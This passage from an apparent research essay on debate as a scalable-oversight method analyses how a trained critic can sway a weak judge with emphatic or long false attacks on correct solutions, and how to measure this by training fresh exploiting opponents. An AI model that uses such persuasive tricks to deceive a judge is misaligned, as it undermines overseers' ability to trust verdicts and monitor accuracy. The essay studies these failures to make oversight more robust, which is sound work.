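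How much this misleads a judge depends on how the judge treats the critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a one-sided defence of the answer on programming and logic problems, using five pairs of models and no training. Debate improved the judge's classifications for three pairs and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. But a judge that can check an untrained critic's claims may still fail against a critic that has learned, over thousands of debates, what the judge overlooks.

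### Why a KL penalty would hardly deter these critics

The penalty for an emphatic tone, as for other persuasive tricks, depends on how rare it is in the reference policy, and it is probably not rare. If one in 20 of the reference policy's critiques has the tone that sways the judge, always writing in it incurs a penalty of only 0.03 at τ = 0.01. A critic that gains 0.2 from the tone would still benefit from always using it.

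The penalty would match the gain only at τ = 0.067. At that strength, a critic that always made a sound refutation found in one in 1,000 of the reference's critiques would incur a penalty of 0.46. It would then drop most such refutations along with the tone.

Long critiques don't necessarily incur a large penalty either. A critic that keeps the reference's style but writes only its longest 2% of critiques diverges from it by 3.9 nats, however many words they contain. The penalty does discourage length if the critic also drifts slightly from the reference at every token. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, and so a penalty of 0.2 at τ = 0.01. But the critic could avoid most of that added penalty by drifting less.

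A word limit is more reliable because it removes long critiques, including correct ones, whatever they would gain.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, did use a KL penalty. They trained a variant in which a prover splits a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. Both players were copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the penalty discouraged the prover from diverging from its original version. They report that the players still exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because the prover updated once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, which gave it about 20 updates to learn a complicated game. The estimator was also trained to give accurate probabilities rather than to beat the prover, so the game wasn't zero-sum.

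### Low exploitability with a dishonest critic

Emphatic critiques can also be part of an equilibrium. In this invented game, the entries are the probabilities that the judge accepts the solution.

| | Plain critique | Emphatic critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A correct solution raises the proposer's payoff by 0.4 whatever the critique, and an emphatic critique lowers it by 0.4 whether or not the solution is correct. So at the only equilibrium, the proposer always gives a correct solution and the critic always attacks it emphatically. Exploitability is zero, yet the critic misleads in every debate and the judge rejects half of the correct solutions. Wells and co-authors saw a similar combination of better solutions and worse verdicts.

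Some developers would accept this outcome. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they consider it acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the answers are correct. They still find the critic's behaviour worrying, because the word limit that contains it may also stop the judge from hearing about subtle errors. Unreliable verdicts also leave developers unable to monitor accuracy on problems without an answer key.

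Suppose now that the critic has no word limit, and that a long, emphatic critique reduces the judge's acceptance to 0.02 for correct and wrong solutions alike. The proposer then gains nothing by being correct. Any proposer policy, even one that is always wrong, has zero exploitability when paired with this critic. The value of the game is 0.02 and no proposer's guaranteed acceptance can be below 0, so every proposer is within 0.02 of optimal, and a bound of 0.02 on its loss would hold without any training. This may be what happened in the runs without word limits, where the critic won nearly every debate and accuracy collapsed.

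### Training a fresh opponent

The theoretical bounds are upper limits on exploitability. We can get a lower limit by experiment. Freeze the critic y and train a fresh proposer x̂ to beat it, then freeze the original proposer x and train a fresh critic ŷ to beat that. The fresh players can do no better than exact best responses, so

u(x̂, y) − u(x, ŷ) ≤ gap(x, y).

Freezing one player gives its opponent a fixed environment, so standard reinforcement learning applies. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combined reinforcement learning with a tree search in which the new opponent could use the frozen player's policy. They tested the method on games where the exact gap is known, with frozen players that included an agent trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and several that followed simple fixed rules.

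| Game | Frozen player | Exact gap | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | A2C agent | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker (a tiny poker game) | A2C agent | 4.78 | 93% |
| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 4.74 | 86% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted bets | Plays at random | 8.80 | 99% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted bets | Always calls | 2.33 | 69% |

The units differ between games, and the first three results use neural networks rather than exact tables. An older search method built on poker knowledge found 99% of the gap against the player that always calls, but only 65% against the random player. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of opponent and use the largest gain.

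An opponent that plays well in general is a poor substitute for one trained to exploit a particular player. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what it could have won from the A2C agent. Similarly, a trained critic's win rate against the proposer may be an unreliable guide to how well the worst-case critic would do.

Fresh opponents can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit a version of an AlphaZero agent from early in training, but not versions that had trained at least twice as long. Better players existed, because even the finished agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the fresh opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A fresh critic would have the same problem if it could win only by replying with a 50-digit factor of some number.

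In Go, the fresh opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero agent that had won every game against two established programs. Giving the agent more time to search delayed the discovery but didn't prevent it. The exploit depended on the scoring rules usually used in computer Go. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero. A fresh critic might likewise find a flaw in the judge even when the proposer's solution is sound.

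These tests require a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments ran for a day, using 64 specialized chips to play and four to learn. In Leduc poker, where an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to calculate, the trained opponent took 150 seconds.

### What the gain shows over the course of training

Developers can repeat the test on successive versions of a model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports training opponents against fixed versions of Solly, a Liar's Poker agent. In a three-player game, the opponent's average reward was about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the figures alone could also mean that the later weaknesses were harder for a small network to find.

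The choice of opponent can even change which agent looks safer. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* found that when the exploiter had only a few samples, two of the trained agents were less exploitable than an agent that imitated human play. The comparison was less clear against the strongest exploiters found for each agent.

Timbers and colleagues suggest that the effort needed to find an exploit is informative. A strong chess player with one hidden weakness and a player that always resigns can both have the maximum exploitability, but an opponent needs far more training to beat the strong player. Plotting the opponent's gain against its training time would distinguish the two.

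### A worked interval for debate

Suppose developers have trained a pair of debaters in the standard example, and the proposer's average payoff against the critic is 0.55. A new critic lowers that payoff to 0.40, a gain of 0.15 for the critic. A new proposer raises it to 0.60 against the original critic, a gain of 0.05 for the proposer. Total exploitability is therefore at least 0.20.

Exploitability could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1, because the worst-case bound of 235 is too large to narrow the range. If fresh opponents could always find at least 69% of the gap, as they did in every test in the table above, the upper limit would fall to 0.29. The failure in chess is a good reason not to assume they can do this in text.

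The measurement also affects the guarantee based on the honest policy's divergence. When only the proposer is penalized, that guarantee falls by δ, the gap left in the penalized game, and the fresh critic's gain counts fully towards δ. For honest arguments found in one reference text in 1,000, the earlier limit on the proposer's loss was 0.07. With δ at least 0.15, that limit rises to at least 0.22, before subtracting what the proposer's own divergence offsets. A stronger critic would raise δ further, and failing to find one doesn't put an upper limit on δ.

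Even the lower limit has sampling error. If each average payoff comes from 1,000 debates scored as a win or loss, the gain of 0.15 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. Picking the best of ten fresh critics and reporting its result on the same debates would also exaggerate the gain. Developers should choose the strongest critic on one set of debates and measure its gain on another.

### Tests on language models

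*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses this kind of split on language models playing matching pennies. In this game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. For each prompt, the paper uses half of a model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure that action's payoff. The opponent's gains ranged from 16% of its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Giving the models access to a randomizer reduced the gains to between −1.5% and 13.7%.

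A negative gain means that the chosen action did worse on the new replies than equilibrium play would have. The model may still be exploitable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the gain of −1.5%, but the confidence bounds for an opponent who knew its exact choice probabilities run from 0 to 14.3%. For Gemma 4 31B they run from 6.3% to 16.3%, so it was exploitable even with a randomizer.

Experiments can give an upper limit here because the opponent has only two choices, with known payoffs. The only unknown is how often the model makes each choice, which we can estimate more precisely with more samples. In a free-text debate, we can learn more about a frozen proposer's arguments by taking more samples, but we still won't know the best possible reply to them.

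Newly trained opponents have also exploited language models in games that involve longer texts. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used three games in which players can cooperate or take advantage of each other, including one where they exchange messages before dividing coins. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B at its low thinking setting, because it cooperated too readily. They failed to exploit a frozen agent that Piche and colleagues had trained with a method designed to reward cooperation and punish greed. These results show that training a language model against a frozen one is practical, but they don't translate into the duality gap used for debate, because the games are not zero-sum.

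Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on trained debaters. Kenton and colleagues came closest by playing each version of the proposer and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both players improved at first, and their win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles, which suggests that training had settled down. But the opponents came from the same run and had learned similar habits, so they may all have missed the same attack. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers, but they rewarded it for right verdicts, not for beating the proposer, so it doesn't provide such a test either.

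A proper test of debaters should give the fresh critic every advantage the rules allow. The critic should have no KL penalty, but it should keep the word limit if that limit is part of the game. Developers can also tell the critic the correct answer or help it write the reply, because exploitability counts any text the critic could submit, however it was found. In the example of the 100-digit number, someone who already knows the factors could supply one and measure how much the critic gains.

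Developers would then need to read the debates that the fresh critic won. If its gain were 0.15, for example, 0.12 might come from false but emphatic attacks on correct solutions and 0.03 from real errors that the original critic had missed. Developers would need a better judge to address the false attacks and a stronger critic during training to address the missed errors.
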